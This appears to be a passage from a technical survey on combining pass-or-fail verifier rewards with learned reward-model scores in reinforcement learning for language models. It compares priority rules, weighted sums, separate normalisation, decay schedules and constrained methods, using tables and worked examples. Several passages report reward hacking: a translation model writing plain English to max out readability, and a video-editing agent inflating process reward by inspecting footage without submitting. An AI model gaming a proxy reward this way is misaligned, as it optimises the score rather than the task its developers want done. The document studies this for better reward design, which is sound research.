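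Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on sets of 2,000 problems and compared HERO with each of its two signals alone. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Training problems | Test problems | HERO | Verifier only | Reward model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 62.0 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 66.3 | 57.1 | 54.6 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 56.8 | 47.4 | 55.1 |
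| Hard to check | Hard to check | 56.5 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 58.8 | 56.1 | 55.1 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 64.1 | 58.9 | 54.0 |

HERO had the highest average in every row, and also with a weaker 8-billion-parameter model. After training on easy problems, though, the weaker model scored lower with HERO than with the verifier on one of the hard-to-check tests (28.4% against 31.6%). The verifier did worst relative to the other methods when the training answers were hard to check, as expected from its low recognition rate.

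Much of the benefit came from grading the wrong answers. In an ablation, Tao and colleagues gave every correct answer the same reward and graded only the wrong ones. This raised average accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on easily checked tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on harder ones. They attribute the gain to the extra information about different kinds of error, though some answers marked wrong may have been correct ones that the checker missed. The finding favours a full ranking over gates that ignore the learned score when an answer fails. *PROGRS*, the method in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also uses PRM scores among wrong answers, but first subtracts the average of those scores so that wrong answers, however fluent, gain no reward on average.

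An appendix compares HERO with a weighted sum of the two rewards. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verifier, the sum scored 57.6%, 58.7% and 55.9% on the easily checked tests, while HERO scored 62.0%. On the harder problems, the sum scored 60.2%, 61.4% and 60.4%, while HERO scored 73.2%. Part of HERO's lead comes from the extra weight it gives to varied prompts. Without that weighting, HERO scored 60.8% and 69.4%, which cuts its lead over the best sum to 2.1 and 8.0 points.

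This is better evidence for priority than the G3PO comparison, because these sums probably did let wrong answers outrank correct ones. AceMath's scores go far above 1, with averages above 30 in some training runs. If the sum used them without rescaling, a wrong answer whose learned score was more than 9 points higher would outrank a correct one, even with 0.9 of the weight on the verdict. But HERO changed the scale of the learned scores as well as the order, so its better results still can't be attributed to priority alone. A fairer comparison would be with a sum of the verdict and a learned score rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

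### What the learned score adds within a verdict

If most of the benefit comes from putting correct answers first, using a better reward model to break ties should add little. Tao and colleagues found something like this when they replaced HERO's 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times as large. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 62.8% on problems with easily checked answers and fell from 73.2% to 71.4% on those with answers that are harder to check.

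Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, provide a sharper test. Their method, RLRR, sorts responses by verdict, then puts shorter correct answers first, and finally uses the order given by a reward model that compares several responses at once. It compares lengths in bins of 2,048 tokens, so small differences don't count. For a group of eight, a response with verdict v in place ρ gets the reward

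$$v + 0.1\tanh\left(\frac{8}{\rho} - 1\right)$$

The bonus ranges from 0 for last place to almost 0.1 for first, too small to overturn a verdict. RLRR also limits the advantages so that a correct answer never gets less than −0.001 and a wrong one never more than +0.001. In a group of eight with mixed verdicts, correct answers are always above the average reward and wrong ones below it, even with the bonuses, so the limits matter only when all eight responses have the same verdict.

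When Niu and colleagues stopped sorting by correctness but kept the rest of the method, average accuracy over six benchmarks fell from 47.1% to 45.7%. They then kept correct answers first but shuffled the responses within the correct and incorrect groups. On four benchmarks, ordinary GRPO averaged 36.3%, the shuffled ranking 37.5% and the learned ranking 38.0%. The shuffled ranking therefore kept 1.2 of the 1.7 points that the learned ranking gained over GRPO.

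The limits on advantages could plausibly explain why a random order helps. When all eight answers are correct, GRPO makes no update, but RLRR encourages some of them and discourages none by more than a trace. When all eight are wrong, RLRR does the reverse. The net update is therefore in the right direction, whatever the order. Results with other group sizes only partly support this explanation. RLRR led GRPO by a point with groups of eight (55.3% against 54.3%), but both reached 55.4% with groups of sixteen, which are less often all correct or all wrong. Groups of four are more often all correct or all wrong, so RLRR's lead should have been larger there, but it was only 0.4 points (54.5% against 54.1%).

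The tie-breaker among correct answers matters more in *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images. Some correct answers contradict the reasoning that precedes them. In one case, the model's reasoning led to −11 but its final answer was 10, and the verifier gave full reward because 10 was right. Training on outcome reward raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but a stricter measure that excludes such cases rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%.

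Jia and colleagues had a language model rank the passing responses to each question side by side, then adjusted their rewards by between −0.5 and +0.5 according to rank. Ordinary accuracy reached 55.9%, and strict accuracy, which also requires a language model to judge that the reasoning fits the answer, reached 54.7%. Adding a process reward model's (PRM's) average step score, which lies between 0 and 1, to the outcome reward gave only 49.1% and 46.8%. Neither method could rank a wrong answer above a correct one, yet their results differed by almost eight points in strict accuracy. The strict measure may share some of the training judge's biases, but the gap in ordinary accuracy was also nearly seven points. Even with correct answers ranked first, the PRM did harm, since the model trained with it was less accurate than the one trained on outcome reward alone.

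A weak score can have this much effect because GRPO and similar methods rescale whatever differences remain within a group. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a pass-or-fail reward and a secondary reward, each standardised separately as in the method GDPO. If all eight responses are correct and one has a secondary reward 0.01 lower than the rest, that response gets a score of −2.47. In a group with four perfect responses and four failures, each failure gets only −1.87, so a correct answer with a trivial flaw can be penalised more than a wrong one.

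Leng and colleagues keep the priority of the main reward but treat all fully correct responses as equal. Within each group of responses, they replace the secondary scores with the closest set of scores that never reverses the main order and gives every fully correct response the same value. When every response in a group is correct, the secondary reward has no effect. In mixed groups with a pass-or-fail verdict, the secondary scores keep only the average difference between correct and wrong responses, which reinforces the verdict. Across three models and four kinds of task, this method scored higher on average than seven other methods and than leaving out the secondary rewards. On mathematics, the secondary reward favored short answers and was not a learned score, though the rescaling works the same way for both.

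People who agree that correct answers should come first can still disagree about whether to rank those answers against each other. Jia and colleagues rank them because a correct answer can rest on bad reasoning. Leng and colleagues treat them as tied because a secondary reward that decides the whole update can undo progress on the main task. The choice depends on whether the secondary reward measures something that the developer wants and the correctness check misses.

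### Rules that resemble priority

Developers used rules that gave one reward priority over another before verifiable rewards became common. When Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in 2023 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, it used separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was a known safety risk or the response's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

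This resembles a target in goal programming, since safety on ordinary prompts stops counting once a response reaches the threshold. Even below the threshold, safety doesn't take strict priority. A response with a safety score of 0.14 gets 0.14, while a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.10 gets 0.10, so the less safe one ranks higher. Both scores were also learned, so the rule didn't use any verified outcome.

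More recent work uses the word "lexicographic" for several different procedures. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the priority order to choose which teacher model the policy should imitate, not to build a reward. *EvoIdeator* (2026) builds a reward for generating scientific ideas and describes it as imposing a strict hierarchy. A language model marks each idea on five primary goals, such as feasibility and sound method, and four secondary ones, such as writing and length. If an idea meets at least four primary goals, its reward is the number of primary goals it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of goals it meets, primary and secondary.

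This formula doesn't always put primary goals first. An idea that meets all five primary goals gets a reward of 5, while one that meets three primary and all four secondary goals gets 7. If the second idea improves to meet a fourth primary goal, its reward drops from 7 to 4. Even an idea that meets only one primary goal and all four secondary goals ties with the idea that meets all five primary goals.

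The trained model nevertheless did better than the untrained one on all five primary goals after one round of feedback. This is weak evidence for the priority rule, because the trained model's first drafts met only about 1.5 primary goals on average in testing. Most of those drafts would have fallen under the second branch of the formula, which is a sum with equal weights. Multiplying the number of primary goals by five and adding the number of secondary goals would give the intended order, since four secondary goals could then never outweigh one primary goal.

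## The case for a weighted sum

A weighted sum with a large enough weight on the primary goals would have repaired EvoIdeator's reward, so supporters of sums can claim the main benefit of strict priority without a special ranking rule. A sum takes one line of code, has one number to tune, and works with any training algorithm that accepts a reward. It also preserves how far apart the learned scores are, which ranking discards.

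### Trade-offs and corrections

Let w be the weight on the verdict v, and 1 − w the weight on the learned score p. A response then earns

$$R = wv + (1 - w)p$$

Averaged over everything the policy might produce, this is w times the success rate plus 1 − w times the average learned score. The weight therefore determines how much the learned score must rise to make up for a lower success rate. With w = 0.8, losing one percentage point of success is worthwhile if the average learned score rises by more than 0.04. That tradeoff is reasonable if the learned score measures something users want, such as clear explanations, but bad if it only approximates the verdict.

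A weighted sum can also let one noisy signal correct another. The best rule-based checker in Tao and colleagues' tests rejected almost a third of the correct answers, and strict priority would rank each of those below every answer that passed. If the checker has weight w = 0.4 and the learned score has weight 0.6, a rejected answer with a learned score of 0.95 gets a reward of 0.57, while an accepted answer with a learned score of 0.1 gets 0.46. How often such reversals are right depends on the error rates of both signals. The same weights would also let a convincing wrong answer beat a clumsy correct one, so a developer can't have both this correction and response-level priority.

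### How large the weight must be

If p lies between 0 and 1, the hardest case for priority is a correct response with p = 0 against a wrong one with p = 1. The correct response earns w and the wrong one 1 − w, so the correct one is ahead whenever w is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the two can tie. If the learned scores span a range of S instead of 1, the condition becomes

$$w > (1 - w)S, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w > \frac{S}{1 + S}$$

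A range of 30 therefore needs a weight above 0.968, and a score with no upper limit has no safe weight. This is a simple case of the equivalent weights that Sherali studied.

The developers of Alibaba's mathematics models dealt with unlimited scores by squashing them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, combined the verdict with a reward model's raw score m in the formula

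$$r = \sigma(0.5m) + (v - 1), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns any number into one strictly between 0 and 1, so correct responses earn between 0 and 1, and wrong ones between −1 and 0. A correct response with a raw score of −4 gets 0.12, while a wrong one with +4 gets −0.12. GRPO cancels the −1 because every response receives it, leaving a sum with equal weights. Equal weights are exactly at the threshold of 0.5, but a correct and a wrong response can't tie because σ never reaches 0 or 1.

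Squashing also limits how much reward the policy can gain by exploiting the proxy. If the raw score rose from 5 to 30, roughly as the average did when Tao and colleagues trained on a reward model alone, this reward would rise by less than 0.08.

Yang and colleagues trained only on problems that earlier models had solved in two to five of eight attempts, and sampled 32 responses to each. A policy that solves a problem a quarter of the time will fail all 32 attempts only about once in 10,000 groups, so the learned score would seldom determine an update alone. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.6% on the MATH benchmark, close to the 84.0% scored by the previous generation's 72-billion-parameter model. New training data also contributed to this result, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the combined reward.

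### Two tests of adding a second reward

*Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, compares a correctness reward alone with the same reward added to a reward model's score, using grade-school mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 10 and any other answer earned 0. Training used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, with six different penalties for drifting from the starting model. The correctness reward alone gave better results on the mathematics test, and adding the reward model's score made results noisier, especially the average over all benchmarks. *Tulu 3* recommends against using the reward model's scores.

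This result counts against adding a general reward model to an easily checked task, but not against every weighted sum. The comparison varied the drift penalty but not the weight on the learned score, so a different weight might have worked better. The reward model was also useful in the same recipe as the starting point for the network that PPO uses to predict rewards.

A small secondary reward helped in Gupta and Gupta (2025), *Bootstrapped Mixed Rewards for RL Post-Training*. They trained a tiny four-layer model on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver fills a grid from clues. One reward was 1 for a fully solved puzzle. The other measured how closely the model followed the order in which a standard solver fills the cells, whether or not its entries were right. Reinforcement learning on the solved reward alone raised accuracy from 27.9% to 32.6%. Four mixtures of the two rewards reached between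 35.2% and 36.3%, and the best gave the ordering reward only 1% of the weight.

Gupta and Gupta's test shows that a weighted sum can add useful information while keeping the main goal dominant, though it covered only one task and its ordering reward came from a rule, not a learned model. They divided each reward by its average before training so that its weight would reflect its actual contribution. Filling the cells in random order would earn an average ordering reward of about 0.37. Even with 25% of the weight, a perfect order could therefore add only about 0.7, while solving the puzzle added about 2.7.

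### How group normalisation changes the weights

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, so a reward's influence depends on how much it varies within the group as well as on its weight. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that in large groups, if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is σ_i/σ, where σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i after weighting and σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum.

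Even with a fixed weight, the relative influence of the verdict and the learned score changes from problem to problem, depending on how many responses are correct. In a group of eight responses with w = 0.8 and learned scores whose standard deviation is 0.1, the weighted verdict varies 20 times as much as the weighted learned score if four responses are correct, and about 13 times as much if only one is. If none is correct, all the variation comes from the learned score.

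In mixed groups this usually favours the verdict, because an even split between 0 and 1 has the largest standard deviation possible for numbers in that range. When both scores are continuous, neither has this advantage. Ichihara and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Japanese, using the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model scored 0.99 for readability by writing simple English with no Japanese.

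Raw preference scores can cause similar trouble when combined with a pass-or-fail check. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combines a learned preference score with a checklist of whether the generated image matches the request, and describes the weight as extremely hard to tune when the spreads of the two scores differ greatly.

### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) identifies another problem with summing rewards before normalizing them. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same if the second response earns both rewards.

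GDPO standardises each reward within the group, applies the weights, adds the results, and then rescales the sums over the whole training batch. Before that rescaling, the second case gives −1.41 and +1.41, while the first stays at ±0.71. Liu and colleagues also describe three responses that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. GRPO makes no update because every total is 1. With equal weights, GDPO makes no update either, because the two standardised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues say that it does.

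The problem also arises with continuous scores. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL*, which presents a method for training image captioners, that adding rewards together leaves GRPO unable to distinguish combinations with the same total. This doesn't happen with a verdict and one learned score between 0 and 1 if w is above 0.5, because two responses then have equal totals only if they match on both signals.

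GDPO is more useful for this pair of rewards because the weight still scales the learned score's effect when every response in a group fails. With a weight of 0.1 on the learned score, two failures with different scores get advantages of +0.1 and −0.1 before the batch step, whereas a summed reward gives them +1 and −1.

The drawback is that a narrow spread of learned scores now counts as much as a wide one. In this group of four, the learned scores differ by at most 0.04, yet both methods weight the two signals equally.

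| Response | Verdict | Learned score | Advantage, summed first | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 0.50 | +0.98 | −0.41 |
| B | pass | 0.52 | +1.02 | +1.00 |
| C | fail | 0.54 | −0.98 | +0.41 |
| D | fail | 0.52 | −1.02 | −1.00 |

Separate normalisation stretches the 0.04 gap between A and C into 2.83 standard deviations, while their verdicts are only 2 apart. Training then discourages a correct answer and encourages a wrong one because of a difference that may be noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result about GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation makes the minimum noise in an update inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the rewards' standard deviation, with the same noise in them, quadruples that minimum.

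As Pronesti and colleagues point out, separate normalisation doesn't guarantee that correct answers come first. A larger weight can restore the guarantee, though. In a group of G responses, two standardised learned scores can differ by at most √(2G), while the standardised verdicts of a correct and a wrong response always differ by at least 2. Correct responses therefore stay ahead if

$$\frac{w}{1 - w} > \sqrt{\frac{G}{2}}$$

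For groups of four this means a weight above 0.59, and for groups of eight above 0.67.

### What changing the weight did in practice

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO with simple rule-based rewards and no learned ones. On a tool-use task, they rewarded correct calls and correct format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted responses, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which would likewise stop the weight from cancelling in a group of failures. That version never learned the format, and none of its test responses were correctly formatted.

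In the mathematics experiments, models received rewards for correct answers and for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. All three models stayed within the limit more often on every benchmark when trained with GDPO than with GRPO. GDPO's effect on accuracy was less consistent. The 7-billion-parameter model was more accurate with GDPO on three benchmarks and with GRPO on two.

They then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. A short wrong answer now earned less than any correct one, so the rewards under GRPO already ranked the responses in each group as a developer would want. Yet weights of 0.75 and 0.5 hardly changed how often responses to AIME competition problems exceeded the length limit. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly reduced the pressure to be brief. They attribute this to the model optimizing a much easier reward first unless that reward's weight is small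 enough to offset the difference in difficulty.

Making the length reward conditional on a correct response had a larger effect. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model with both weights at 1.

| Length reward for | Method | Mean accuracy, five benchmarks (%) | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME responses over the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 68.0 | 55.4 | 85.6 |
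| Any short response | GRPO | 68.3 | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| Any short response | GDPO | 68.9 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Short correct responses | GRPO | 68.3 | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| Short correct responses | GDPO | 70.3 | 57.7 | 12.3 |

The condition removed the reward for short wrong answers, and both methods did better on AIME. But GRPO's mean accuracy didn't change, so conditioning helped overall only when combined with separate normalisation. Conditioning also made the effect of the weight more predictable, since lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long responses. This is good evidence that weights can fail when one goal is much easier than the other. Whether a learned score behaves like a length limit depends on how easily the policy can raise that score.

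### Correct answers with negative advantages

Putting correct answers first doesn't ensure that training reinforces them. *GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step. It shows that a correct proof can receive a negative advantage when other rewards are added to Lean's verdict. If the correct proofs have a lower average reward than the whole group, at least one of them must receive a negative advantage.

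They also say that it happens only then, which is wrong. Suppose w is 0.6, three correct responses have learned scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and a wrong one has 0.8. The rewards are 0.96, 0.96, 0.64 and 0.32, with a mean of 0.72. The correct responses average 0.85, well above the mean, but the third gets a normalized advantage of −0.30. The update makes that response less likely even though its reward is higher than the wrong response's.

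In their experiments, the verdict was +1 or −1. The model also earned two other rewards, each between −1 and +1, for avoiding repetition and for being short. They report averages over ten runs.

| Training reward | MiniF2F proofs found (%) | Putnam problems solved | Mean MiniF2F length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 84.8 | 27 | 9,641 |
| Equal sum of all three | 83.2 | 24 | 7,903 |
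| Verdict sets the sign | 85.3 | 31 | 9,008 |

In the last row, the verdict determines the sign of each advantage, and the other rewards determine only its size. When a high enough share of a problem's proofs are correct, the method returns to ordinary GRPO advantages. This method kept some of the savings in length without losing accuracy. But each model trained on the share of hard problems that suited its method best, which was 30% for this method and 20% for the others, so the sign rule may not explain the whole difference.

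The equal sum was also a poor example of a weighted sum. A short failed proof without repetition could earn +1, while a long, repetitive correct proof could earn −1, because the two secondary rewards had a combined range of 4 and the verdict had a range of only 2. Yan and colleagues would have needed to more than double the verdict's weight to rank every correct proof above every failed one.

### When tuning is enough

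Giving every advantage the right sign takes a larger weight on the verdict than ranking every correct response above every wrong one. In the hardest case, a group has only one wrong response, and every response has a learned score of 1 except one correct response, which has a score of 0. The correct response with the 0 avoids a negative advantage only if the weight w is at least 1 − 1/G. The same weight ensures that no wrong response in a mixed group gets a positive advantage. The table gives the smallest weight that guarantees each property when learned scores are between 0 and 1.

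| Guarantee in every mixed group | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ranks above wrong, summed first | above 0.50 | above 0.50 | above 0.50 |
| Correct ranks above wrong, normalised separately | above 0.67 | above 0.74 | above 0.80 |
| No correct response discouraged, summed first | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.969 |

These are worst cases, and lower weights will often be enough. Tuning the weights is adequate when the learned score has a fixed range, most groups contain both correct and wrong responses, and the developer checks that the success rate rises on problems kept out of training. Under those conditions, a weighted sum can rank responses in the same order as strict priority, although the size of the updates may differ, as it did in Pronesti and colleagues' comparison with G3PO.

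Tuning the weight fails when the scores are unbounded, or when the secondary reward is so much easier to earn that the policy pursues it first. It also fails in groups where the verifier gives every response the same verdict, because normalisation then cancels the weight. To reduce the learned score's effect in those groups, a developer has to change the normalisation or the conditions under which the score counts.

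## The case for using the learned score early or under a constraint

A fixed weight gives the learned score the same influence throughout training, although its usefulness and risks change. The score is most useful while the policy rarely succeeds, because the verifier then fails almost every response and provides little to learn from. The risk is greatest after long optimisation, when the policy has had time to find responses that the score overrates. This is a reason to reduce the learned score's influence as training goes on, or to make it depend on how well the policy is doing at the task.

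### Starting with the lesser goal

The share of groups in which all eight attempts fail drops from about two-thirds at a success rate of 5% to 17% at 20% and 0.4% at 50%. As the policy learns, the groups in which only a learned score can distinguish the responses therefore mostly disappear, except those in which every response is correct. *VeriGate* uses a process reward model only where the verifier's marks are uninformative. It also warns that in groups with no successes, the drift penalty can make the policy worse on hard problems.

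The danger grows in the meantime. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, not on how many updates it has had, so a schedule based on the number of updates matches the danger only roughly.

Starting with the learned score reverses the order of goal programming, which optimizes the most important goal first. A solver can optimize that goal directly, but a pass-or-fail reward gives a policy that never succeeds no indication of how to improve. Goal programming also prevents later stages from worsening the results of earlier ones. Staged training passes on only the trained policy, so the last stage can undo anything the policy learned before it. If the last stage uses outcome reward alone, the learned score affects the result only through that stage's starting policy.

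The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes two schedules of this kind. DELTA-Code first rewards a program for the share of tests it passes, and later only for passing them all. SRL first rewards steps that resemble an expert's, and later only correct outcomes. DELTA-Code's early reward still comes from running tests, so it carries less risk than a learned score.

*ExpRL* (2026) uses dense rewards only in a preparatory phase, in which a language model judges how closely a response matches a reference solution. It argues that these rewards needn't reflect success perfectly as long as they lead the policy to explore productive lines of reasoning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) goes further and hypothesizes that dense rewards can teach a behaviour whose initial probability is extremely small. Its mathematics experiment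 used a single problem and gave partial credit for finding any of five components of the known solution. Because this reward was designed to be unusually accurate, the experiment can show what an ideal learned score would do, but it tells us much less about an ordinary one.

*RSPO* (2026) uses dense rewards to find useful attempts for part of its training data, but it updates the final policy using only outcome rewards. Across its agent tasks, average success rates were 4.87% higher than with GRPO and 6.6% higher than with PPO. A mistaken dense reward can waste attempts, but it can't directly reward a failure in the final policy's updates.

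### A decay schedule in video editing

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) compared a fixed weight with a decaying one. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model that handles text and images, to edit film trailers with software tools. The model chooses which shots to use in Content Selection, puts shuffled shots in order in Narrative Sequencing, decides where each shot starts and ends in Rough Cut, and adds dialogue, music and transitions to a finished sequence of pictures in Fine Cut. They trained it on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films.

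The process rewards came from another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored each turn +1, 0 or −1. New relevant information, a verified correction or an edit that clearly made progress earned +1. Routine work earned 0, and errors or persistent repetition earned −1. Zhao and colleagues averaged three such judgements per turn and gave turn t of response i the advantage

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

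Here the outcome term is the usual GRPO advantage, and the process term standardises the turn's score against the same turn in other responses to the task. One run used the outcome term alone. Another kept the process weight λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. The decayed run continued from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20, with

$$\lambda(u) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u - 20}{10}\right)^3$$

for each update u between 20 and 30, and zero afterwards. The weight fell quickly, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25.

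Standardising the two terms separately matters for a schedule like this, because if GRPO standardised their sum instead, the learned score would keep its full influence on groups whose outcomes are all equal until its weight reached exactly zero.

The table shows the average test scores, which range from 0 to 1, and the share of runs that reached their limit on turns or text before finishing.

| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall | Runs cut off (%) |
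|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1 |
| Decayed process weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2 |

With a fixed weight, the model did better than under outcome reward only on Fine Cut. On Content Selection it did worse than before training, scoring 0.482, about what an agent would get by selecting every shot (0.478).

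The training curves show proxy exploitation. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before submitting a result. It took 85 turns on average to put shots in order, compared with 32 for the model trained on outcomes alone. The scoring rules may explain this, since another look at the footage could earn +1, while writing an answer to a file could count as routine work and earn 0. Because training compared turns at the same position, a turn that submitted an answer could get a lower advantage than one that inspected more footage.

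Removing the process reward undid most of this damage, but some of the habits remained. The decayed run still made about 100 tool calls per task, twice as many as the outcome-only run.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that outcome reward helps less on Fine Cut because its long runs mix good and bad turns, which outcome reward can't separate. Their process judge rated 17% of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns as positive and 36% as negative. On the other task types, it rated at most 13% as negative.

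However, almost nine-tenths of the decayed run's overall lead over outcome reward came from Fine Cut, where the quality score comes entirely from a model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A program verifies only that the edit is complete, playable and about the right length. On the two task types that a program scores in full, the decayed run lost 0.017 on Content Selection and gained 0.052 on Narrative Sequencing. The process judge and the outcome judge are different models, but both belong to Google's Gemini family and may share preferences. The process judge couldn't listen to the audio, though, so shared preferences about sound probably didn't influence the policy much.

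Each result comes from a single training run, and testing each model four times doesn't show how much another run would differ. The fixed and decayed runs shared their first 20 updates, so they give a fairly clean comparison between keeping the weight at 0.5 and removing it. But Zhao and colleagues didn't try a smaller constant weight, such as 0.1, which might have given the same benefit without a schedule.

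### Adjusting the weight with a multiplier

A schedule sets the learned score's influence in advance, whereas a constraint can make that influence depend on measured performance. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) developed such a method for video games in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. Their dense signal was a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it encouraged exploration rather than estimating quality.

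Let J(π) be the average total task reward of policy π, which equals the success rate if each attempt earns 1 or 0, and let I(π) be the average total bonus. The method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), aims to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) + I(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi')$$

The constraint admits only policies that do as well on the task as any policy can, and the bonus chooses between them. This is policy-level priority with no tolerance. Since the best achievable return is unknown, EIPO trains a companion policy, π_J, on the task reward alone and uses its return instead. It then turns the constraint into part of the objective:

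$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\, \max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) + I(\pi) + \alpha\,\big(J(\pi) - J(\pi_J)\big)$$

The number α is a *Lagrange multiplier*, an adjustable price for falling short of the constraint. For any given α, the policy maximises (1 + α)J(π) + I(π), which is a weighted sum. Training adjusts the weight by the rule

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \beta\,\big(J(\pi) - J(\pi_J)\big)$$

where β is a step size, and α never goes below zero.

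Suppose α is 0.5, so the task reward has a weight of 1.5 and the bonus a weight of 1. To keep the numbers readable, let β also be 0.5, although Chen and colleagues used 0.005. If the main policy succeeds on 40% of attempts and the task-only policy on 50%, the difference is −0.1, so α rises to 0.55 and the next updates put slightly more weight on the task. If the main policy succeeds on 60% instead, the difference is +0.1, so α falls to 0.45 and the bonus has relatively more influence.

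The same rule could adjust the weights on a verdict and a learned score that runs from 0 to 1. With α at 0.5, the verdict would have 60% of the total weight, and α would have to reach 3 to raise that to 80%. But with GRPO on the summed reward, α would cancel out in groups where every response fails, just as a fixed weight does. EIPO avoids this because it uses PPO, which doesn't standardise rewards within a group.

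Requiring the maximum return can also make α grow without limit, because no finite weight reaches that maximum when the frontier is curved. Allowing the return to fall slightly below the maximum avoids this.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five training runs for each method and game. They measured how likely a run of one method was to score higher than a run of another, averaged over the games. Runs that added the novelty bonus with a fixed weight had a 0.49 probability of outscoring runs that used the task reward alone, no better than chance. The bonus greatly improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, but lowered them in James Bond. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of outscoring the task reward alone.

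EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of beating a fixed decay schedule. In most games α rose during training, much as it would under a decay schedule. In some it fell, because more exploration helped late in training. In Carnival, the score jumped late in training as α fell. A schedule that always removes the dense signal by a set time would have missed this gain.

EIPO's advantage was smaller where exploration is hard. On games where the bonus already helped, EIPO's average score was slightly above the best fixed-weight version's, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Its gains were also less consistent with a different novelty bonus and the same settings. EIPO has no schedule to tune, but its starting multiplier and step size may still depend on the dense signal.

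### Doing at least as well as the heuristic

On hard tasks, a policy trained on the task reward alone may learn almost nothing, and matching it is then a weak requirement. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, therefore changed the companion policy. They worked on robot control, where engineers write dense *heuristic* rewards, for example for moving a hand closer to a handle. If H(π) is the average total heuristic reward and π_H is a policy trained on that reward alone, their method, Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), solves

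$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H)$$

The multiplier follows the same rule as in EIPO, with the heuristic-only policy π_H in place of π_J. The task reward gains weight when the main policy does worse on the task than π_H, and the heuristic reward gains weight when the main policy does better. Each policy collects half of the data, and both learn from all of it.

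Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 29 simulated tasks with professionally designed heuristics, using five training runs each. HEPO beat the heuristic alone with a probability of 62%. A fixed sum of the task and heuristic rewards did slightly worse than the heuristic alone, possibly because no single weight suited all the tasks. EIPO did better than the task reward alone but no better than the heuristic. Potential-based shaping adds rewards in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, but it did no better than the task reward, so preserving the best policy evidently doesn't ensure that training will find it.

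They also asked twelve graduate students to write heuristics for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. On a scale where the professional heuristic alone scores 1, PPO with the students' heuristics averaged 0.44 and HEPO averaged 0.94. HEPO did clearly better than PPO with nine of the twelve. Two students had made a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

This is encouraging for anyone with an unreliable dense reward, but HEPO received the task reward as well as the heuristic, while PPO received only the heuristic. The main results for the students' heuristics don't include a baseline trained on a fixed sum of the two rewards, so they can't show how much of the gain came from HEPO's constraint.

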